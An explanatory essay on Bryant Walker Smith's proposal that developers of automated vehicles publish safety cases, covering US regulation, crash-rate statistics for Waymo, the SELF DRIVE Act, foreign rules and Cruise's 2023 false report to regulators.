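# Bryant Walker Smith's public safety case: asking developers of automated systems to explain why they should be trusted

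## What is a public safety case, and what gap is it meant to fill?

A public safety case is a public argument, backed by evidence, in which the developer of an automated system explains why that system is reasonably safe. The term comes from Bryant Walker Smith. According to Governing's profile *Bryant Walker Smith*, he is a law professor at the University of South Carolina and has a degree in civil engineering. He writes about the levels of driving automation, the industry's scale from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where a system can drive anywhere. In 2024, he was vice-chair of a committee that advised the US Department of Transportation on automation.

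Smith developed the idea for automated vehicles, which are driven by an automated driving system. Such a system is hardware and software that together do all of the driving, at least under stated conditions, without a human having to watch the road. Companies in this field already write ordinary safety cases. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, defines a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company decides that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver, together with the supporting evidence. A company can keep this document private, but Smith wants regulators and the public to be able to read and challenge it.

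### A safety standard with no test for driving

The United States ordinarily regulates cars through performance standards, which set measurable results that a product must achieve in a repeatable test, such as stopping within a given distance from a given speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, writes the standards, and each manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet them, which is called self-certification. No official approves the design before sale, as an authority in the European Union would under type approval. NHTSA steps in later, through investigations and recalls.

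The arrangement works only where somebody can write the test. Federal standards have to be objective, which means the same test under the same conditions must give the same result. Brakes and seat belts suit that requirement much better than driving does. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explain that the safety of an automated vehicle depends on its behaviour, which used to be the human driver's responsibility, and that no design specification can settle how a vehicle will behave among other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A regulator could write a repeatable test for one manoeuvre, such as braking for a dummy that steps off the kerb, but nobody has agreed on a set of such tests that adds up to competent driving, or on a passing score. As recently as October 2025, the *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) from the Center for Auto Safety,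 a US consumer group, offered regulators questions to ask in the absence of federal and state standards.

In May 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a rule for testing automated vehicles on public roads. A commenter had complained that the draft did not quantify how safe a vehicle had to be. The department replied that federal regulation relies on self-certification and that its own rule was consistent with this. Smith, in *Something Interesting in California's New Automated Vehicle Testing Rule*, thought the reply made the federal requirement sound vaguer than it is. His point was that a carmaker that self-certifies under federal law is certifying that it meets particular standards, and that where no standard exists, "self-certification" means only that the company vouches for itself.

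Smith divided the question of how safe is safe enough into four: what level of safety is appropriate (that of an average driver, a sober one, or something better than either), what metric is meaningful, what proof is sufficient, and who decides in each case. Nevada, the first state to regulate automated driving, had avoided most of these questions by asking companies that wanted to test to post a bond and to have already driven 10,000 miles. The state assumed that a developer able to meet those conditions would have its own means and motives to be careful. Critics in California found this approach too deferential.

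### From a tentative suggestion to three statements

Smith's alternative was at first a stopgap, described in one sentence of the 2014 post. Until NHTSA produced answers, developers could make "public safety arguments" about their systems, which outsiders could scrutinise and independent reviewers could check. These arguments would serve as proxies for firmer findings of safety. Smith called the approach inchoate and said he was interested in it, "though by no means committed to" it.

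By 2015 he had worked it up into a seven-step procedure for regulators, and in January 2016 the idea got its name. Smith, in *New Years Resolutions for Developers of Automated Vehicles*, urged every serious developer to make a "public safety case" explaining how the developer

- defines reasonable safety,
- will satisfy itself that its system is reasonably safe, and
- will continue to do so over the lifetime of the system.

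Smith expected candour from developers to correct public expectations that were too high or too low, reassure regulators who were wary of declaring a novel system safe, and create a norm against which to measure amateur efforts. He added that some developers would find their systems too immature to support a public safety case, and that the public would learn something useful from hearing them admit it.

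The later formula appears in slides for a June 2019 talk in Ottawa, where Smith (2019) asked a developer to make three statements: this is what we're doing, this is why we think it's reasonably safe, and this is why you can believe us. He calls the answer a company's safety philosophy. That November, Smith (2019) linked it to the older term in *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, advising regulators to expect a company to vouch for its technologies through a public safety case. The wording has barely changed since. Smith (2026) presented the same three elements to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026, in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, and said that a safety case has to be a "living document" open to questioning and routine updating.

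A company could satisfy three short sentences without explaining much, so the detail matters. Most of that detail comes from *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements* (Smith, 2020), a list of questions for journalists.

A full explanation of "what we are doing" covers where the vehicle drives, in what traffic, who is watching it (from the driver's seat, a car behind or a remote centre), how often those people step in, and what the vehicle does when something blocks its path. Smith separates the level of automation a developer is aiming for from the level at which its system currently functions, and a candid developer gives both. For example, a shuttle company may correctly label its vehicle level 4, which needs no human driver for safe operation, even though an attentive employee on board keeps it at level 2 in practice.

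Smith wants a company to explain why it thinks its system is reasonably safe. If it uses safety drivers, it should explain why it believes a safety driver is enough, and if it uses none, why it believes none is needed. He also wants the explanation to go beyond the vehicle and cover hiring and supervision, management philosophy, software updates and the plan for when the technology becomes obsolete.

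Under *Why you can believe us*, the company has to account for its earlier promises, including the ones it missed, and describe occasions when a human had to intervene as well as those when the system worked without intervention. In his written replies to senators, *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) added that others must be able to obtain and verify the data, which must cover failures as well as successes.

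The two formulas differ more than their shared label suggests. The 2016 version concerns only how the developer convinces itself. The later version adds a plain description of what the company is doing and a demand for reasons why an outsider should believe the developer. It also moves the system's lifetime into a separate promise that Smith wants companies to make and keep. The definition of reasonable safety, which came first in 2016, dropped out of the formula, and by 2020 Smith wrote only that a company "may also have to" give its own view of what reasonable safety means. This is a loss because the definition bore most directly on his questions about level and metric, and a company can now make all three statements without naming a threshold that it could fail to meet.

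### How many miles would proof take?

A public safety case relies on an argument rather than a crash count because, in Smith's view, the counting takes too long. In a press interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *How Self-Driving Car Makers Measure Their Own Progress*, he doubted that any company would drive far enough to prove statistically that its system matched a human, and said everyone would therefore have to take "a leap of faith, or at least a hop." In his 2026 replies to senators, he wrote that direct proof needs "literally millions of miles."

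If a fleet has a true death rate of r per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing no death in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on the death rate is the value of r at which a record with no deaths would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln(0.05), or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r, a fleet therefore needs to drive about 3/r miles without a death.

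Smith told the Senate that about 100 Americans die in traffic every day, or about 36,500 a year. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so the death rate r is roughly 1.14 per 100 million miles, and 3/r is about 263 million miles.

The 263 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the requirement to about 416 million miles. Even a system whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only about a 22% chance of completing 263 million miles without a death. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would be expected to kill about three people during the test.

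### What the robotaxi record settles

Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, its latest published total. One company has therefore driven the distance that Smith thought unlikely. It is unclear whether that distance proves anything about deaths, because Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound on the death rate at about 1.10 per 100 million miles, just under the national rate. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.75. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets in the cities where it operates.

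Less serious harms happen far more often, and the evidence on them is strong. The last column applies the 3/r rule to each human benchmark to give a sense of scale.

| Crash outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference | Event-free miles needed to beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% | 1.9 million |
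| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% | 14 million |

The bottom row represents about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and counts them regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's vehicles drive most. Drivers never report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales up the human figure for injuries. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations.

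This is still a company evaluating its own safety, so an outside study published in July 2026 carries particular weight. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports on level 4 vehicles from all companies, filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where a human was driving left 736. They then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and well-known brand. Two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They acknowledge that the method is subjective, but it filters out minor scrapes that a robotaxi company must report and a human driver would ignore.

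Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), nearly the same as Waymo's own figure despite a different method. Nobody had reported a fatal crash involving a level 4 vehicle in the period.

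The city figures show why Smith's question about metrics matters. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the institute's researchers found a crash rate 35% below that of humans in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin. Waymo's own comparison found an injury crash rate 90% lower than that of humans in San Francisco and 84% lower in Austin. The two comparisons cover different periods, and the institute counted police-reportable crashes while Waymo counted crashes in which somebody was hurt. Neither measure is wrong, but a regulator who wanted a single pass mark would have to choose between them.

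Trusting Waymo to cause fewer injuries than human drivers no longer requires a leap of faith on the streets where it has driven most. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey cautiously concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

There is much less data beyond that. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles with no crash causing serious injury or death. At the city's human benchmark of 0.22 such crashes per million miles, it would need nearly 14 million miles without one before the record meant much statistically. The count starts again from zero in every new city, unless someone can argue that experience elsewhere carries over. Software updates raise the same problem, because a succession of releases drove the 271.3 million miles and the next release has driven none of them. Waymo, which has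 driven the most miles in the industry, accepts this. It describes its crash statistics as a check made after deployment, and says that its claim to be "safe enough" rests on the safety case, the argument it completes before releasing a new configuration.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. In any case, a new system could be shown to be safe this way only after the public had borne the risk of gathering the evidence. Smith's 2019 slides distinguished judging a system after a failure, when it can be compared with a human or a rival system, from judging it before deployment, when he would rely on confidence in the developer. The robotaxi record has made the first kind of judgement much easier, but it helps with the second only to the extent that a new system resembles earlier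 ones.

Some failures don't show up in crash counts. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help at dead traffic signals that they overwhelmed the company's remote staff, and the stalled vehicles added to the gridlock. Smith pointed out to the senators that his federal advisory committee had warned of this problem a year earlier, and that a regional blackout or a large earthquake would be far worse. A low injury rate on ordinary days is not evidence that a developer has planned for such emergencies. Smith wants its safety case to include realistic plans for them.

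## How would a regulator use a public safety case?

Smith's procedure for regulators makes the developer argue that its system is safe and leaves the agency to decide whether the argument is good enough. He called this "delegating the safety case" and set it out in 2015 with state motor vehicle departments in mind. It has seven steps:

1. The manufacturer documents its design, testing and monitoring, including what it still plans to do.
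2. It presents the documents publicly as a safety case.
3. The agency and anyone else with an interest comment.
4. The manufacturer answers the comments in public.
5. The agency decides whether the safety case is reasonable.
6. The manufacturer certifies that its product adheres to the case.
7. The manufacturer sells the product.

At step 5, the agency finds that the manufacturer has argued its case reasonably, not that the vehicle is safe. The manufacturer then certifies that its product matches that argument. If it sells a car with less testing than it described, its certification is false even if the car never hits anyone.

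Smith's lecture slides, *Developing Danger*, give the procedure a different beginning and end. The developer first names an activity and the regulatory action it wants, such as approval in advance, a ruling on an unclear law or an exemption from a rule. The agency ultimately makes that action conditional on compliance with the safety case. This design is stronger because the agency can withdraw its permission if a product later departs from its safety case. The 2015 list ends with a sale and includes no consequence for such a departure. The slides also cover services, which matters for a robotaxi company that never sells a car.

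### Company X applies to register its cars

In the slides' example, Company X wants a state's department of motor vehicles to register its new automated vehicles. Some states already have the legal power to refuse. Smith cites a New York statute that lets the motor vehicle commissioner refuse to register any class of vehicle whose characteristics make it unsafe on the highway.

Company X documents its design process under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. It publishes this documentation, its test and simulation results, and its plans for monitoring and updating the cars, and argues that together they amount to a reasonable approach to safety. Academics, consumer groups and competitors then raise concerns, and Company X must either substantiate its case or modify it.

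Suppose a university group objects that the simulations included very few pedestrians at night. Company X could produce more evidence on night driving, or it could restrict the cars to daylight until it had some. If it chose the restriction and the DMV found the amended case reasonable, the DMV would register only vehicles that Company X certified as complying with that case. A car that drove at night would then violate the terms of its registration.

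Smith's proposal combines procedures that regulators already know. The agency's verdict comes from European type approval, and the manufacturer's certificate comes from American self-certification. The public exchange resembles notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the responses before making it final. Smith takes the discussion of alternatives from environmental impact statements. Company X might have to explain, for example, why it relies on remote staff instead of putting an attendant in the car. A US agency that has studied a project's environmental impact can still choose the more harmful option, but the DMV in Smith's example can withhold registration if the company's argument is poor.

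### What approval would mean in court

An approved safety case would probably be used in lawsuits after a crash. Smith leaves its legal effect to each state and compares it to negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. A company's failure to follow its safety case could be evidence, or even proof, of negligence, a defect or misrepresentation, while compliance could be evidence or proof that the company behaved reasonably.

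If a state treated compliance as "proof" rather than "evidence", an injured pedestrian could lose a lawsuit because an understaffed department had once accepted a weak argument. A jury could still disagree with the department if compliance were only evidence.

This is hard to settle in advance, as federal law shows. By statute, meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. But Smith described to senators two Supreme Court decisions that reached different results. In one, a federal standard let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, and the Court barred a victim's claim over a missing airbag. In the other, the standard let them choose between lap belts and lap-and-shoulder belts, and the Court allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt.

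### Delay, caution and the other costs

Smith lists delay, caution, stasis, capture and a compliance industry as difficulties, but doesn't elaborate on them. His general answer is that progress replaces one set of problems with another, hopefully smaller, set. He discusses some of these difficulties further in his other writing.

Delay is the easiest problem to foresee, since public comments and replies take time and a refusal at the end could waste years of development. Smith suggested that regulators and developers start working together early, so that the outcome does not depend entirely on one late decision. That would help the developer, but some of the most important conversations would then happen before the public had seen anything.

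Regulators have reason to be cautious because they will be blamed for a death in a vehicle they approved, but rarely for deaths that a rejected vehicle might have prevented. Smith recognised this imbalance and wrote that many road deaths appear only in local obituaries, while a death involving an automated vehicle would make national front pages. His procedure gives regulators wide discretion and asks others to defer to their judgement. This may protect an official from being overruled in court, but it does little to reduce the press coverage that would follow a death.

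The slides' version is enforceable because registration depends on following the approved case. That condition could also cause stasis, since a developer may put off a useful software change to avoid reopening the case. Smith replies that a safety case can cover the product's whole life, including what the company will do as it learns from experience on the road. The DMV could then approve a process for making updates. However, neither list of steps includes a stage for revising the case or a rule for deciding which updates need a new round of comments.

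The slides contain no specific response to the problem of capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Publishing safety cases should help, because competitors and consumer groups can see what the agency accepted. The slides also contain no specific response to the problem of the compliance industry, which publication may make worse by rewarding companies that hire consultants to write impressive documents. The cost of consultants would burden a small developer more than it would burden Waymo.

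In 2015, Smith accepted that some developers could justifiably worry about disclosing trade secrets, and said they would have to disclose only what was necessary to demonstrate a reasonable safety case. This limit is sensible but hard to apply, because detailed test results and records of failures are among the most useful evidence for outsiders and may also be what competitors would most like to have. A company could give the sensitive material only to the agency, but academics and watchdogs would then be commenting on an incomplete argument. Smith's rule does at least put the risk of withholding too much on the developer, since the agency can refuse if the remaining case is unconvincing.

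### Can a motor vehicle department judge what is reasonable?

Smith conceded that state vehicle agencies generally lack NHTSA's technical resources. He thought they might have more legal flexibility than NHTSA, because the federal requirement for objective tests may not bind them. But an agency with the discretion to judge a developer's argument may still have no staff who understand it.

Public comments would fill part of the gap. A department with no simulation expert can still notice that three university groups have made the same objection and that Company X has not answered it. The department would find it harder to judge the dispute if the company answered and the experts still disagreed. The comments will also be uneven, since competitors have a commercial interest in finding fault and academics have limited time. A small company's shuttle in a small city might attract no comments.

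Another of Smith's 2015 proposals, requiring companies to carry product liability insurance, may suit such a department better. A manufacturer would have to persuade an insurer that its product did not pose an unreasonable risk, which Smith described as another way to delegate the safety case. An insurer can afford engineers and loses money if it believes a bad argument. However, it would be judging its likely payouts, which are not the same as harm to the public, and it would negotiate in private. A department could require an assessment by an insurer or independent engineer and publish it with the safety case. Without such help, a department with no technical staff could check that a safety case was complete and that the company had replied to its critics, but could not reliably judge whether those replies were sound or merely plausible.

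### Other ways to regulate

The United States has already tried having developers publish safety arguments without a regulator ruling on them. In 2017 NHTSA issued guidance inviting developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering 12 topics, including crash protection, cybersecurity and the conditions in which a system can operate. The agency did not approve the assessments and could not require anyone to write one. This approach avoids delay, gives companies no approval process to capture, and provides the public with some information at little expense. But a company can publish a brochure, ignore every question about it and carry on, so the approach includes Smith's second step but not his fourth or fifth.

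Fixed performance tests are a stronger alternative, and NHTSA now favours them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, described the plan in an interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs, develop tests to measure them, and aim to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether their vehicles meet the requirements. An official reading a safety case cannot give them that certainty, and tests also apply the same standard to famous and unknown companies.

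Recent failures strengthen his argument. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Any regulator could have put both situations on a list of tests, and Waymo's own safety cases had not prevented either problem. Tests would make a good minimum requirement, but a company can tune its software to pass them, and they cover only the situations that their writers thought of. The tests also do not exist yet. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026), NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium in July to develop performance standards with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation. In September, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s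 Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* listed the first competency standards for automated vehicles among its goals.

A regulator could instead require companies to conform to an industry standard for safety cases, such as UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. UL 4600 lists the hazards and subjects that a case should address and calls for independent assessment, which would spare a DMV much of the work it is least able to do. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, and a company can conform to it without publishing anything. It would therefore work better as a checklist for steps 1 and 5 of Smith's procedure than as a replacement for the procedure.

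The remaining option is to rely on liability alone. Courts don't need a standard set in advance, claimants can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish, and the prospect of paying damages gives every developer a reason to be careful. Smith values how juries push manufacturers to keep up with new technology when federal standards fall behind. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and damages cannot undo a death. Companies can also use arbitration clauses in their terms of service to keep their own passengers out of court. Smith's procedure adds a check before deployment and still allows lawsuits afterwards, as long as states treat approval as evidence rather than proof.

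### The SELF DRIVE Act

Safety cases have begun to appear in bills in Congress. Other industries used them before Smith applied the idea to cars, so this doesn't show that Congress took the idea from him.

The main bill is U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February. As introduced, it would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The case must present claims, arguments and evidence supporting the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury." It must describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can operate, the hazard analysis, and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge the system's performance acceptable. It must also explain how the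 vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as obeying traffic law and responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. The Secretary of Transportation would have until September 30, 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard.

The bill keeps the documents and the sale from Smith's seven steps but drops most of the steps between them. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the Secretary on request. It does not have to publish the case or answer comments, and no official has to find the case reasonable before the vehicle goes on sale. The bill would make more crash data public while protecting confidential business information. It would also require manufacturers to report their mileage to the government every quarter, but this requirement would expire after five years.

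The safety case would also weaken the states' authority. The bill's preemption clause, which sets federal law above state law, would stop a state from prohibiting the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle if its manufacturer had developed the required safety case. This would apply even if no official had read the safety case, whereas in Smith's procedure a company has to persuade someone to get permission.

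Smith told senators that preempting state law on automated driving was "at best premature and at worst dangerously counterproductive," and raised a dozen questions about the bill's wording. Several of them bear on his own procedure:

- Could a state still require an automated driving company, its system or its vehicles to hold the equivalent of a driving licence?
- The bill preserves state power over vehicle registration. Could a state use that power to keep a whole make or model off its roads?
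- If a manufacturer runs its own robotaxi service, can the state regulate the service at all?
- What happens to the safety case after one year, or ten, and may a state require the company to update it?

Company X's application could go ahead as Smith imagined it only if a state may refuse to register an entire model. If the state may refuse only individual vehicles, its DMV cannot make registration depend on the developer's argument.

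He asks about updates because federal vehicle standards generally apply to new vehicles at the time of sale. The bill directs the Secretary to require a safety case for "each ADS version" (ADS stands for automated driving system). That might cover a major software release sent to cars already on the road, but the wording is unclear. The bill also doesn't clearly require a manufacturer to revisit its safety case when the software stays the same but the roads change, or when crashes show that one of its assumptions was wrong.

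The bill has made little progress. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, found no further committee action, floor vote or Senate counterpart by late November. It estimated a 1% chance that such a law would be enacted before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress takes over.

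A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers trucks and other commercial vehicles. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe it in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, although only a House committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2. The bill would require the Department of Transportation to write a standard within two years. Under that standard, manufacturers would have to show, through a documented safety case, that an automated truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. This is a firmer test than "unreasonable risk" because it sets a level of safety. Congress has not enacted this bill either, and has instead extended the existing transport law to December 11 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026).

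### Who reads the case elsewhere

Governments outside Washington are more willing to have an official judge the developer's evidence, but they rarely invite the public to join in.

| Rules | Who sees the developer's case | Who judges it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's procedure | Everyone | The agency, after comments | Yes |
| SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | The Secretary of Transportation, on request | Nobody has to before sale | Not required |
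| Britain | The government | The Secretary of State for Transport | Not required |
| European Union | A national approval authority and its technical experts | The approval authority | No |
| UN draft regulation | The approval authority, in countries with type approval | The same authority | Not required |
| California, driving permits | The DMV | The DMV | Not required in full |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which answers Smith's question about how safe they should be. The government plans to have the full system operating in 2027. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the authority examines the manufacturer's documents, including its written argument for safety. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management and has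 the vehicle tested. The UN text also combines a safety case with an audit of the company, and its drafters prepared a parallel version for countries that use self-certification. In April 2025, California's DMV proposed adding a safety case to its permit applications.

Another Californian agency, the Public Utilities Commission, has the closest thing to Smith's public exchange. A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides must submit a passenger safety plan to the commission. Outsiders can read the plan and protest, the company replies, and the commissioners vote. In August 2023 they voted three to one to approve expanded services by Waymo and Cruise, over the objections of San Francisco's transport agencies. However, the commission was deciding about passenger service and left the safety of the driving to the DMV, which held no comparable public exchange on the companies'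 permits.

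## Why judge the company, and can its own account be believed?

In Smith's procedure, the developer writes the safety argument and has the most to gain if a regulator accepts it. He defends this by claiming that a company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its vehicles. His article "The Trustworthy Company" contains the full defence, but in late November 2026 he still listed it in *Publications* as forthcoming in the Georgetown Law Journal. Until the journal publishes it, the argument is available mainly in slides from a 2019 talk and in the documents he gave the Senate in 2026.

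As Smith presented it to the senators, the argument has five steps:

1. Companies drive automated vehicles, through machine agents (the driving hardware and software) and human agents (such as remote assistants).
2. An automated vehicle is therefore only as safe as the companies responsible for it.
3. It is much harder to determine a vehicle's safety in advance than to evaluate its performance after a crash.
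4. Regulators and the public can assess a company's trustworthiness, meaning its integrity, in advance.
5. Trustworthiness is therefore the best proxy for the vehicle's safety.

The claim that companies are drivers is partly a proposal about the law. The 2019 slides describe a model state law under which an "automated driving provider" identifies itself to the state and represents that its vehicle can obey the vehicle code. The provider is then the legal driver until a human deliberately takes over. This suits a robotaxi company that writes the software, owns the cars and supervises them, but it is less clear whom to judge when several companies share the work. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, used contractors in Arizona for remote assistance, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). An assessment of Cruise's integrity alone could miss a badly run contractor.

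The second step is true if "company" covers everything that goes into the vehicle, including the engineers' skill. But the fourth step is about integrity, which is only one part of that. *Corporate trust and trustworthiness* (Hadani, 2026) lists ability, benevolence and integrity as three dimensions on which people assess trust. Smith's argument moves from a company's overall quality to its honesty without showing that the two are correlated.

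The third step was stronger in 2019 than it is now, at least for a company with Waymo's mileage. The fourth is difficult for a start-up with no record, and an established company may have been honest only because honesty had not yet hurt its interests. California's Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's expansion in August 2023, and by October Cruise was misleading the public about a crash. It is easier to detect dishonesty than to confirm honesty, so this kind of assessment works better for rejecting companies than for approving them.

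In the slides, Smith gives further reasons for relying on the company. Emerging technologies are complex and keep changing, developers have the expertise and access to make a safety case, and regulators who lack answers can still ask better questions. These reasons show that a regulator has to depend on the developer for information, which makes a dishonest developer dangerous, but they don't show that integrity predicts safety better than a driving test or an outside audit. The "best proxy" claim therefore remains an assertion.

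### Honest companies with unsafe cars, and the reverse

An honest company may trust a simulation that leaves out an important hazard, and its public safety case will then honestly describe an unsafe car as safe. Smith's framework offers some protection, because the company has to explain why it thinks the car is reasonably safe, and outsiders may spot the mistake. An honest company should also improve faster, since it admits a failure and looks for related ones. Smith told the senators that one unforeseen risk "points to many more foreseeable risks." Integrity is therefore a better guide to how well a company will manage a vehicle over ten years than to how safe the vehicle is on its first day.

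A dishonest company can also build a safe car, if its engineers are good and only its executives lie. Smith says such companies "do not belong on our roads." This is reasonable when the company supplies nearly all the evidence, because nobody can then tell whether its cars are safe. It is harder to defend when outsiders have good data of their own. If an independent study found that a dishonest company's cars injured far fewer people than human drivers did, banning them would lead to more injuries. Fines, new management and an outside monitor might be better. Smith says that people should be concerned about automated driving but terrified of conventional driving, so he has reason to take those extra injuries seriously.

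### The promise to the public

The three statements in a public safety case are the first part of what Smith asks of a trustworthy company. The company must also promise to market only what it believes to be safe, to be open about its system's limits and failures, and to put things right after a failure. It keeps this promise by managing public expectations, supervising the product for its whole life and mitigating harms "promptly, fully, and publicly."

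The slides and the Senate testimony both refer to what the company "believes" to be safe, but *The Trustworthy Company*, an outline on Smith's website, uses "reasonably believes." A founder whose faith in the product is sincere but foolish keeps the first version of the promise but not the second. The stricter wording lets a regulator ask whether the evidence justified the belief, which makes competence part of the assessment again.

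Smith tells regulators to look for early breaches of trust, and the 2019 slides list five:

- making hyperbolic claims,
- misrepresenting evidence,
- failing to update technologies,
- exploiting the litigation process, and
- forcing confidential settlements.

Smith's 2026 testimony to senators also addresses forced arbitration, which requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. He said a trustworthy company might still arbitrate, provided the process was accessible, transparent, voluntary, reviewable and "genuinely remedial." Forced arbitration clauses often rule out class actions, so a fault that affects thousands of people turns into separate disputes that are too small to pursue. He is particularly concerned about passengers who are blind or otherwise unable to drive. They can't take their own car if they dislike a robotaxi company's terms.

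Confidential settlements hide patterns in a similar way. Smith describes this as buying victims' silence and misleading the public. However, an injured person may want privacy, and may get more money by agreeing to it. A settlement that kept the payment secret but left the facts of the crash open would address most of Smith's concern.

### Safe enough before and after

To decide whether a system that has failed was safe enough, Smith asks in the 2019 slides whether it was

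- at least as safe as a human in that manoeuvre,
- at least as safe as a comparable system, and
- safer than the last system to fail.

Comparing the system with a human in the same manoeuvre prevents a company from excusing a blunder by citing a good average. Comparing it with the last failure means that every company has to learn from its competitors' crashes. Together these conditions are so demanding that a system that avoided most human errors would still fail if it occasionally made a mistake no human would make. This standard is sensible for judging whether a company should have done better, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to take a whole fleet off the road.

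Smith finds the pre-deployment question "tricky" and asks only for "reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of our trust." This test has no threshold for the vehicle's performance. Two careful regulators could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether their confidence was reasonable.

### Cruise's false report

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

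The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes what Cruise did next in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon they filed a written report that was supposed to cover what happened after the crash, and again they left out the dragging. They gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even in a filing ten days after the crash.

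In November 2024, Cruise admitted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to hold off prosecuting if Cruise paid $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and reported to them every year for three years. NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, KSFO reported.

In January 2024, before that admission, Cruise published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials, but the lawyers concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. They said Cruise's staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and they blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude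 to government. This does not directly contradict the later admission, since the lawyers focused on the meetings and the prosecutors charged the written report. But anyone relying on the company's own review would have had a milder picture of its conduct than the one Cruise later accepted.

Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report omitted General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise had also redacted the attached engineering analysis so heavily that readers could not learn how many cameras the car used. He thought Cruise's treatment of the press was the worst part. Its staff had shown journalists an early video that did not include the dragging, and after learning the full story they decided not to update the company's statement. He also objected to Cruise's talk of rebuilding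 trust, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy and Cruise still had to earn trust.

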